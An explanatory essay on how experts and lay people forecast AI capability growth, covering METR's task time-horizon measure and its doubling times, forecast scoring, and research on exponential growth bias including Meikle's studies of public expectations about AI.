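# How Well Experts and Non-Experts Anticipate the Growth of AI Abilities

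## What is being forecast, and who is forecasting

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Governments, companies, researchers and private citizens all do it, if only implicitly, when they plan a law or a career around technology that does not exist yet. The forecasts mostly concern large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, and the agents that developers build by giving these models tools and letting them work through many steps alone.

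Suppose someone without technical training watches an AI agent find and fix a software bug, a task that would take a skilled engineer two hours. Can that person predict what such agents will be able to do in two years?

### Level, pace and date

Forecasting AI abilities involves three judgments that people often confuse. The level of ability is what a system can do now on a specified kind of task, at a specified success rate. The pace is how fast that level rises. The date is when it reaches a specified point, such as human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks (surveys define it differently). Someone who tries a chatbot and is impressed has judged its level but learned almost nothing about the pace.

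Specialists, too, can know the current level of AI ability and still misjudge how fast it will grow. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, Cotra knew that the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. Cotra's central guess for the end of the year was 24 hours, which implies a doubling roughly every five months. In February, a newer model, Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours, already half the year-end guess. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours by December.

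Forecasters can just as easily overestimate progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back on arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling and might have meant eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but there were none of the large jumps those arguments allowed for.

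Forecasting when AI will reach a milestone requires defining the milestone as well as estimating the rate of growth. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's central date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The date moved partly because Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. But Kokotajlo also reduced the task length required for the milestone from three years of human work to one. At a steady four-month doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines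 Update*, acknowledged that nobody knows which task length corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite length does. They added that people disagree strongly about whether growth will outpace a steady doubling, which also matters for forecasts of take-off, the period in which AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it.

### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Developers usually measure AI ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to score and compare systems. Scores are normally percentages, so they cannot exceed 100. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. A later model could be far more able and score almost no higher on either. This complicates forecasting, because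 a score that rises from 50% to 98% in one year cannot rise as much in the next, however much the underlying ability improves.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a scale with no such ceiling. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run thirty times faster takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and collected more than 800 timed attempts. It gave each task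 the geometric mean of its successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. The researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that had no usable timings.

Next, AI agents attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and METR marks every attempt a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer for humans, and METR fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape, to that decline:

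P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls off, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and the gap is fivefold, its 80% horizon is 24 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the model has a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour task.

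*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, corrects several common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks of around that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a contractor or a recent hire. In one check on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

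### How fast the horizon has grown

METR estimates the pace of growth by plotting each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitting a straight line. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which the original paper estimated at about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026 with 228 tasks, updated the figures. The growth columns below are calculated from the doubling times.

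| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | about 196 days | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| 2023 onward | about 131 days | 6.9-fold | 48-fold |
| 2024 onward | about 89 days | 17-fold | about 300-fold |

The person in the opening example would face a wide range of answers even with METR's data and without exponential growth bias, the tendency to treat growth by a constant percentage as closer to a straight line. Trend extrapolation continues a measured trend by rule, but the forecaster still has to choose which stretch of the record to continue. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January figures. A working month, 167 hours, is about five doublings away. Models would reach it in the middle of 2028 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, or in September 2027 if it doubles every 131 days.

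The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR calculated a post-2023 doubling time of 165 days with its old task set and 131 days with the new one. Most of the difference came from re-measuring existing models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but later measurements reached the limits of METR's task set. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. The January set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned there that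 measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from the news outlet The Information. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is between the two faster rates in the table. The working-week figure is less reliable than the five-hour figure from a year earlier because it is second-hand and most of the human times behind it are estimates.

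### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for error in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the tasks are too easy or the humans too slow, every model's horizon is off by a similar factor, so the slope of the trend changes little. The analysis could not rule out one troublesome case, in which METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks.

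The choice of curve also affects the horizon estimates. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, reported that reasonable alternatives to the logistic fit lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A tenfold gain in horizon may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though the chart shows the two as equal steps.

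The gaps between kinds of work are larger. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimated that horizons for visual computer use, which involves reading a screen and clicking, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Horizons are even harder to estimate for work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The newest models were nevertheless "borderline above the bar" on that task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the group's own work, and none met its standard for employees.

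Ramez Naam, an author and investor, draws the harshest conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, he calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because they depend on converting a general index of benchmark scores into METR horizons, and because everyday work may include requests that nobody could fulfil. Their direction agrees with Hong's result and METR's own. An office worker who finds AI unreliable and an engineer who cites a horizon of many hours can therefore both be right about the level of AI ability, each on their own kind of task.

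### How people state and score a forecast

Forecasters rarely give a single number. Their median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, and their range shows how unsure they are. In January, for example, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40, which implies a roughly 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. For an event that either happens or doesn't, forecasters give a probability.

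The standard way to mark probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better. If the event happens:

- a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- a forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question, so a forecaster whose average is higher than 0.25 has done worse than someone who claims to know nothing. We can learn little from one forecast, since an event with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. Averages over many questions are more informative.

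Scoring also depends on a clear outcome, which is often missing in AI. Cotra's January range left about a 20% chance that the horizon would end the year above 40 hours. That forecast scores 0.04 if the true figure is slightly below 40 hours and 0.64 if it is slightly above, but METR's measurement is far too uncertain to tell these two cases apart. The November figure still suggests that the January median was too low by less than one doubling, and that the March revision to over 100 hours may have overcorrected, though METR had changed its tasks by then and six weeks of the year remained.

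### Experts, superforecasters and non-experts

An expert is someone who works on AI or studies it professionally. A superforecaster is someone with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, usually on politics and economics, and is usually not an AI specialist. A non-expert is a member of the public with neither AI expertise nor a forecasting record. Because the definition of an expert requires knowledge of AI but not a record of accurate forecasts, a distinguished AI researcher may never have had a forecast scored. One person can also be both an expert and a superforecaster.

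Many people are hard to classify as experts or non-experts. An economist who studies automation may understand compound growth and labour markets better than most engineers do, but not know how developers train a model. Some surveys would count that economist as an expert and others would not. A programmer who hands work to AI agents every day has a better sense of their present level than many academics who publish on AI, but may have no view about pace. Staff at an AI company include lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers. Those who see unreleased models know the level months before outsiders can, but they also have a financial interest in what the public expects. The result of comparing "experts" with "the public" can therefore depend on how the organisers classify such people, and on whether they ask about level, pace or date.

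## Why people underestimate growth by doubling

A person who knows that AI time horizons double every few months still has to work out how long they will be in a year or two. Most people get this kind of calculation wrong, usually by guessing too low. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Psychologists first measured it in the 1970s. Economists later used it to explain why some households borrow heavily and save little, and during the Covid-19 pandemic researchers looked for ways to correct it.

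### Measuring the bias

Suppose a quantity starts at y₀ and grows by a fraction i in every period. After T periods it reaches

y(T) = y₀ · (1 + i)^T

When growth compounds, each period's increase applies to earlier gains as well as to the starting amount. With a doubling time d, a starting amount y₀ grows to y₀ · 2^(t/d) after a time t. Someone who overlooks compounding adds the same amount every period and gets the straight line y₀ · (1 + iT), where i is the growth rate per period and T is the number of periods. If $100 grows at 10% per period for 20 periods, the correct answer is $673 and the straight-line answer is $300.

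Many people give answers somewhere in between. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe a person's position with a single number, α:

perceived y(T) = y₀ · [(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) · iT]

The second term vanishes when α is 1, so the person's estimate is correct, while at an α of 0 the estimate grows in a straight line. For values in between, the person estimates as if a share α of the interest earned compound interest and the rest earned nothing. Someone with an α of 0.6 would value the $100 above at about $401.

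Stango and Zinman built on an older formula by the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria, in which people compound growth but use too small an exponent. In its one-parameter version, perceived growth over T periods at rate i is (1 + i)^(βT), where β is 1 for an accurate person and lower for a biased one. This formula implies that people make errors even over a single period, when there is nothing to compound. Levy and Tasoff found that three-quarters of their participants got a single period exactly right, which favours their own formula.

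The participants were 569 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Each had a week to answer ten questions at home, could use a calculator or get help from a friend, and earned 80 cents for every answer within 10% of the correct value. The most common answer was the correct one, but the errors systematically tended towards linear growth. About a third of participants had an α of zero, the median was 0.6, and 96% scored below 1. Neither age nor education predicted the score. Among people of similar income, education and age, complete accuracy was associated with 55 to 90% more accumulated assets than complete bias.

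Levy and Tasoff reserve the term "exponential growth bias" for underestimates that come from neglecting compounding. On some later questions, about the value of regular deposits, a third of the answers were smaller than the sum of the deposits. Levy and Tasoff treat those answers as a failure to add.

### A five-hour horizon and a doubled penny

The leading AI model had a five-hour time horizon at the start of 2026. METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days amounts to 6.9-fold growth a year. At that rate, the horizon was about 0.7 hours a year earlier and grew by 4.3 hours over the year. Forecasters could extrapolate from these figures in several ways.

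| How the forecaster continues the trend | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Adds last year's 4.3 hours again each year | 9 hours | 14 hours |
| Uses the 6.9-fold yearly rate but ignores compounding (α = 0) | 35 hours | 64 hours |
| Uses the yearly rate and partly compounds (α = 0.6) | 35 hours | about 130 hours |
| Compounds fully | 35 hours | about 240 hours |

The biggest error comes from expecting the horizon to grow by the same number of hours each year. At 4.3 hours a year, it would take about 55 years to reach 240 hours. Someone who knows the yearly rate gets the first year right however biased they are, and underestimates growth only from the second. METR's November result was about a working week, much closer to 35 hours than to 9.

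How much people underestimate growth also depends on the period they think in. A forecaster who thinks in steps of 131 days and ignores compounding adds five hours per step, expecting 19 hours after one year and 33 after two. Levy and Tasoff explain that shorter periods leave more compounding to overlook, which gives lenders a reason to quote rates over short periods. The largest British payday lender advertised its loans at "1 percent per day", a rate that multiplies a debt almost 38-fold in a year.

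Intuition fails over long runs of doubling. In an old legend, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on across all 64. Teichman and Zamir (2022) give the total as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains, or 2^64 − 1. A penny doubled 64 times comes to 2^64 cents, or about 184 quadrillion dollars.

Nathan Meikle, a business professor whose experiments apply exponential growth bias to AI, explains the bias with a penny that doubles 64 times. *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, a University of Kansas news story, quotes him as putting the result at "more than 184 billion dollars", which is too small by a factor of a million. The penny passes 175 billion dollars after 44 doublings, and the other 20 multiply that by about a million. It is unclear who made the error,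 but nobody caught it before the story was published.

### The founding experiments

Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on the bias in 1975, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. They showed people five values of a growing quantity, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later one. Each number in this series is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five steps later is 22,026.

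In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar report that most people's answers implied a β of about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw graphs. A β of 0.20 means multiplying by about 1.2 at each step, when the series actually grows by a factor of 2.7. With no other adjustment, someone with a β of 0.20 would continue the series from 148 to about 400, and someone with a β of 0.04 would continue it to about 180. Many participants partly made up for the shortfall by giving larger numbers for every series, however fast it grew. Fansher and Adkins (2022) note that the 1975 underestimates were worse at higher growth rates.

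Taking the problem one year at a time did not help, because people applied the same low multiplier at every step. Seeing more data points made their underestimates worse. In 1978, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students at Leiden three, five or seven points from the same stretch of a curve, with 20 seconds for each problem (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*). Students who saw three points gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven. The researchers suggest that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the points are closer together. If the same thing happens with AI, frequent modest model releases would make progress look slower than one large release a year, even if both led to the same abilities.

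These experiments had a weakness that matters a great deal for AI. Jones (1984) pointed out in *Perception of inflation* that no continuation of 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 is correct unless someone states the rule that produced the numbers. Many curves pass through those five points, so a participant who answered 1,000 had assumed a different curve from the experimenters but had not necessarily made a mistake.

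In a 1983 experiment, Gideon Keren told participants that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in four successive years, and that inflation would stay at 70% for another 13 years. The correct final price is $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70. That is less than the $30.30 that simple interest would give, and close to the $19 that comes from repeating the last yearly rise of $1.24 thirteen times. Jones thought that people were roughly fitting a quadratic curve, which would reach $55.40, and rejected Wagenaar's idea that they compound with the wrong numbers.

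Keren also tested people in Israel, who had lived through years of high inflation. They still underestimated the growth, but by less than the Canadians in the first experiment. The Israelis' answers were above the quadratic curve, while the Canadians' were below it. This suggests that people can learn something about compounding from living with it, at least in prices.

### What survives the criticism

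Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, went further than Jones and judged a seminal study of how lay people extrapolate exponential growth "seriously flawed", even though researchers were citing it more and more. He took the case as a reminder that experienced researchers also underestimate exponential dynamics, and that papers can repeat a mistake for decades when nobody rereads the original.

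It would therefore be unwise to treat 0.20 or 0.04 as constants of human psychology, or to rest the argument on any one early experiment. The direction of the error is much better supported, because researchers have found it with other methods and in other populations. Levy and Tasoff found it among participants who knew the rate, had a week and could use a calculator. In the first experiment of *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected 40 years of savings to grow in a straight line. Econlib (2009) describes a study in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* in which people estimated the total effect of steady economic growth. The true figure was 238.64%, which is what 5% a year produces in 25 years. About nine in ten guessed too low, and at most 15% came within a factor of two.

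In the *Journal of Economic Psychology* study, experts underestimated growth less than other people did. This is weak reassurance about expert forecasts of AI, since Levy and Tasoff found no link between the bias and education. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, also cites evidence of the bias even among people with advanced mathematical training. Doing the calculation seems to protect people, but many don't know when they need to. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered participants help with the arithmetic for a fee and found that the amount people would pay was barely related to how much the help would improve their answers.

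### Ways to reduce it

Stating growth as a doubling time produces the clearest improvement in people's estimates. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) described an epidemic with 974 cases and asked participants how many there would be after 30 days. One group was given the daily growth rate and another the equivalent doubling time. Participants also estimated how many cases a country would avoid by slowing the epidemic from a fast growth rate to a slower one. Each group had 102 to 116 people per question.

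| Question | True answer | Given a growth rate: share biased, median answer | Given a doubling time: share biased, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling in 8 days) | about 13,000 | 65%, 5,000 | 41%, 15,000 |
| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling in 3 days) | about 1 million | 90%, 15,000 | 67%, 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing down | about 985,000 | 94%, 8,600 | 87%, 82,000 |

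Giving people doubling times brought their median answer for slow growth close to the truth. For fast growth, it raised the median from under 2% of the true figure to about a quarter, which is still far too low. One likely reason for the improvement is that people can count doublings. Thirty days contain ten three-day doublings, and doubling 1 ten times gives 1,024, whereas few people can raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power in their heads. METR's practice of reporting a doubling time therefore suits lay readers, although two-thirds of the people in this experiment still underestimated fast growth when they were given one.

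People can expect others to underestimate exponential growth and still underestimate it themselves. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of participants who saw growth rates and 91% of those who saw doubling times thought that other people would underestimate the number of cases. They then underestimated it themselves. The bias described in the paper is confined to versions of the experiment that asked for numbers of cases. Other versions asked about time, such as how many days would be gained by slowing the growth.

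In an older study with a similar result, Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students in Utrecht falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the correct value five years later was 3. Among the students asked to predict that later value, the best quarter were accurate. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with about 0.20 in the earlier work with rising numbers, but the weakest quarter barely improved. Other students, who had to say when a falling series would reach a certain level, did better still. The correct year was always 1980, and even the weaker answers were 1980 or 1982.

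Most rising quantities can also be expressed as falling ones. Population growth, for example, can be reported as a decline in land per person, and AI progress could be reported as the falling cost of a fixed piece of work. The improvement was smaller with graphs. When 27 students compared a rising and a falling curve that would reach the edge of the chart at the same moment, they picked the falling one 67% of the time.

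In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that people saw the spread of the virus as linear, and that correcting this significantly increased their support for distancing. So the error affects what people want governments to do, as well as their answers to puzzles. However, someone can come to support distancing and still forecast the number of cases badly.

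Charts have helped less. Levy and Tasoff gave 185 randomly chosen participants a graph beneath each question that showed $100 growing at the relevant rates over any period they selected. These participants answered no better than the 384 who had no graph.

On a chart with a logarithmic axis, each step up the page multiplies the value by the same amount, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. In theory, this could make the growth easier to anticipate. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* suggests that a logarithmic axis might therefore let people use their skill at extending straight lines.

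Readers of a logarithmic chart still have to convert a height into a quantity, and they can get this wrong. Anyone who reads the axis of METR's chart as linear will see slow, steady progress when the time horizon is actually multiplying. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* examines whether the choice of scale can itself cause misperceptions, and whether mathematical education makes a difference. The case for logarithmic charts is less settled than the case for doubling times. Printing next year's value in hours beside the line would avoid the problem.

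### From the laboratory to AI

In Keren's experiment, participants knew that inflation would stay at 70%. AI forecasters don't know the future growth rate, so Jones's objection applies in full. A person who expects a nine-hour horizon next year has made a mathematical mistake only if they also believe that the horizon grows by doubling. They may think last year's gain was a one-off, or that companies will run short of money or chips. Those beliefs could also be wrong, but teaching people about compound interest would not correct them.

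Specialists can also account for compounding correctly and still forecast too little growth. Cotra's January forecast assumed more than two doublings in the year, but actual growth was faster.

The error from forecasting in a straight line is similar in size to the uncertainty about the growth rate. Starting from five hours, METR's slowest and fastest doubling times give a horizon of about 66 hours or about 1,500 hours after two years, a 22-fold range. The straight-line forecast of 14 hours is too low by a factor of 17 if the middle rate holds, and it is well below even the 66 hours that the slowest rate gives. As long as the horizon keeps growing exponentially at anything near its recorded rates, a person who adds hours will forecast too low, while a person who compounds may err in either direction.

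When growth rates vary from year to year, people can overestimate growth instead. If something grows by 60% and 0% in alternate periods, the equivalent constant rate is 26.5%, but a fully biased person uses the ordinary average, 30%. Levy and Tasoff found strong evidence that people lean towards this average. The effect is tiny compared with the others.

A more serious difference is that exponential growth usually stops. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and Schonger and Sele note that a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, may describe such processes better over the long run. Benchmark scores also level off as they near 100%. Suppose an AI scores 10% on a benchmark and its odds of solving a question double every year. Its yearly scores are 10, 18, 31, 47, 64, 78, 88 and 93%. After the score rises from 10 to 18%, a forecaster who expects the same gain again predicts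 26%, which is 5 points too low. After it rises from 47 to 64%, the same forecaster expects 17 more points a year and predicts 98% two years later, which is 10 points too high. Both errors come from assuming equal yearly gains, though the odds double every year throughout. Someone who has watched several benchmarks flatten near the top may also wrongly conclude that AI itself is slowing down.

People may also base their expectations on watching other people learn. A human learner typically improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists also call this curve exponential, because the remaining error shrinks by a roughly constant proportion, but it bends the opposite way from the curve of a doubling quantity. Zhang, McDougle and Leonard (2025) asked people to predict how learners would progress at Lollitoss, an unfamiliar task that requires hand-eye coordination. People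 predicted the overall shape of the curve correctly, but they expected beginners to start out better, make fewer errors and learn more slowly than they did. So people can picture a curved path well when they have seen many like it. Those who picture an AI system as a human learner would expect its gains to taper off, which describes benchmark scores better than it describes the time horizon since 2019.

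The people in all of these experiments had some idea of past progress, whether from numbers, a graph or long familiarity. Most of the public have never seen a series of time horizons, and judge AI by the chatbots they have recently used and what they have read about it. Exponential growth bias can explain why someone who knows the record expects too little from the next two years. But by itself, the bias would also lead the public to expect human-level AI later than experts do, and the public has often expected it sooner.

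## How people judge AI systems: the experiments

Most research on exponential growth bias concerns money or disease. In the dissertation *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) asked whether the bias also leads people to underrate AI. He ran six studies with American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, and paid each participant between 10 and 30 cents. The results supported several of his predictions, but not the one about when AI would reach human level.

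### What people thought computers could already do

In September 2017, Meikle gave 213 people a list of twelve tasks. For each task, they wrote down the year they thought computers or robots would be able to do it, or had first done it. Meikle judged that computers had already done four of the twelve.

| Task | Median year given | Year of first success, per Meikle | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
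| Beat a person in an image-matching contest | 2020 | 2015 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 2016 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2020 | 2017 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 2017 | 5% |

For all four tasks, the median answer was a year in the future. Meikle took this as evidence that people underrate current AI, which seems right but incomplete. Three of the medians are 2020, the first round number after the survey, and the poker victory had happened earlier in the year of the survey, so many participants may have missed the news. His standard for the cancer task is also generous. He describes a test in which IBM's Watson system reviewed 1,000 cancer patients and, in 99% of cases, picked the same treatments as doctors, which is a different task from identifying the cancer. Someone who answered 2030 might have had a stricter test in mind.

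Four other tasks depended on human judges, such as writing music or news articles that 100 random people could not tell from human work. The median dates ran from 2025 to 2030, and between 15 and 30% of participants thought computers would never do them. The typical participant expected computers to write programs comparable to human ones by 2030, which now looks late. In February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that about 4% of code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, came from a single AI tool, Claude Code. The last four tasks were things no computer had done in 2017. The median date for hosting a game show was 2030, while most participants thought a computer would never write a blockbuster screenplay (52%) or found a religion (73%).

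This study cannot show why people were behind, because a person can be unaware of a poker match without having extrapolated anything. Meikle tested the growth bias separately by asking 455 participants to estimate, without a calculator or scratch paper, what a $1 deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years at one of six growth rates.

| Yearly growth | Correct value after 20 years | Median error, as a share of the correct value | Guessed too low, 20 years | Guessed too low, 40 years |
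|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 76% | 80% | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 98% | 92% | 95% |

Meikle measured errors in dollars, which would grow with the correct answer even if everyone always guessed half of it. Dividing his median errors by the correct values, as in the table, removes that problem and still supports his conclusion that guesses get worse as growth speeds up. At the fastest growth rates, the error approaches 100% of the correct value, the most an underestimate can be off. At 10%, the median error is the same as the error from answering $3, the straight-line figure.

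At growth rates of 250% and 500% a year, more than 94% of participants guessed too low. These fast rates are the relevant ones for AI, because even METR's slowest estimate for the time horizon is a 3.6-fold rise each year, or growth of about 260%. However, the 20-year period is much longer than most AI forecasts cover, and Meikle points out that real forecasters can calculate the answer instead of guessing.

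### Earlier dates than the experts'

People who underrate growth should expect powerful AI later than experts do. Meikle tested this by asking 388 participants questions that other researchers had put to experts. One was about high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The other was about the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human through an hour of typed conversation.

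The public gave earlier dates than the experts. For high-level machine intelligence, the median participant expected a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2055, while the experts had answered 2045 and 2075. For the Turing test, participants gave 2030 and 2050, while the experts gave 2040 and 2075.

The comparison is rough. The experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, several years before the public did, and the Turing test panel consisted of 21 people at one conference. Meikle did not have the experts' individual answers, so he could not test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Still, he had predicted the opposite and reported that the data did not support his prediction.

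Treating the experts' answer as correct is also a problem, as Meikle's own pilot data illustrate. He asked Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell, who described himself as more pessimistic than most experts, thought it would be 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 people on Mechanical Turk was 2055. Meikle offered this as a sign that lay people underrate progress, but 2025 has passed and people still drive nearly all of those miles.

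### Unwelcome conclusions

Meikle's second idea was motivated reasoning, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that suit what one already believes or wants. It has the most influence when the facts are ambiguous. In the University of Kansas story, Meikle says that if his lifetime risk of cancer were 40%, he might recall that he has never had it and guess 20%. The future of AI is very ambiguous, and many people would rather not live in a world where machines outdo them.

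In one study, 802 participants supplied their own assumptions. Each chose how human and computer intelligence compare, from humans being a million times more intelligent to computers being a million times more intelligent, and how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%. Meikle then calculated what their answers implied for 50 years later. Someone who answered that humans are a thousand times more intelligent than computers, and that computers become 50% more intelligent each year, was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than people. Participants rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. A second group did the same exercise with chimpanzees in place of humans.

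Average agreement was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. The gap was wider among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more (4.31 against 4.89). Meikle concluded that people accept the premises but reject the consequences when they are unpleasant.

"Reject" is too strong, since both averages are above the midpoint of the scale. The gap between them could also have innocent explanations. Computers need less ability to overtake a chimpanzee than to overtake a person, so the claim about chimpanzees is easier to believe, regardless of what one hopes. And the participants had stated how fast computers improve now, whereas Meikle's calculation extended that rate for half a century. Someone can consistently think that computers improve by 50% a year and doubt that they will keep doing so until the 2060s. Participants agreed only weakly even with the claim about chimpanzees, which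 suggests that many had doubts of this kind or were startled by the size of the number.

Two further studies varied how pleasant the outcome was. In the first, 639 people rated four predictions, one of which was that by 2060 computers would be capable of most tasks that humans can do today. Some read only the prediction, while others also read a happy ending (people would be free to pursue their passions) or an unhappy one (mass unemployment). Average agreement was 4.16 for the prediction alone, 4.15 with the happy ending and 3.66 with the unhappy one.

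Agreement did not fall when Meikle added a happy ending, even though a happy ending is an extra claim, just as mass unemployment is. The lower agreement with the unemployment version is therefore hard to explain just by readers believing in the computers but not in the unemployment. This makes the study better evidence for motivated reasoning than the chimpanzee comparison, although people may simply have found the happy endings more likely.

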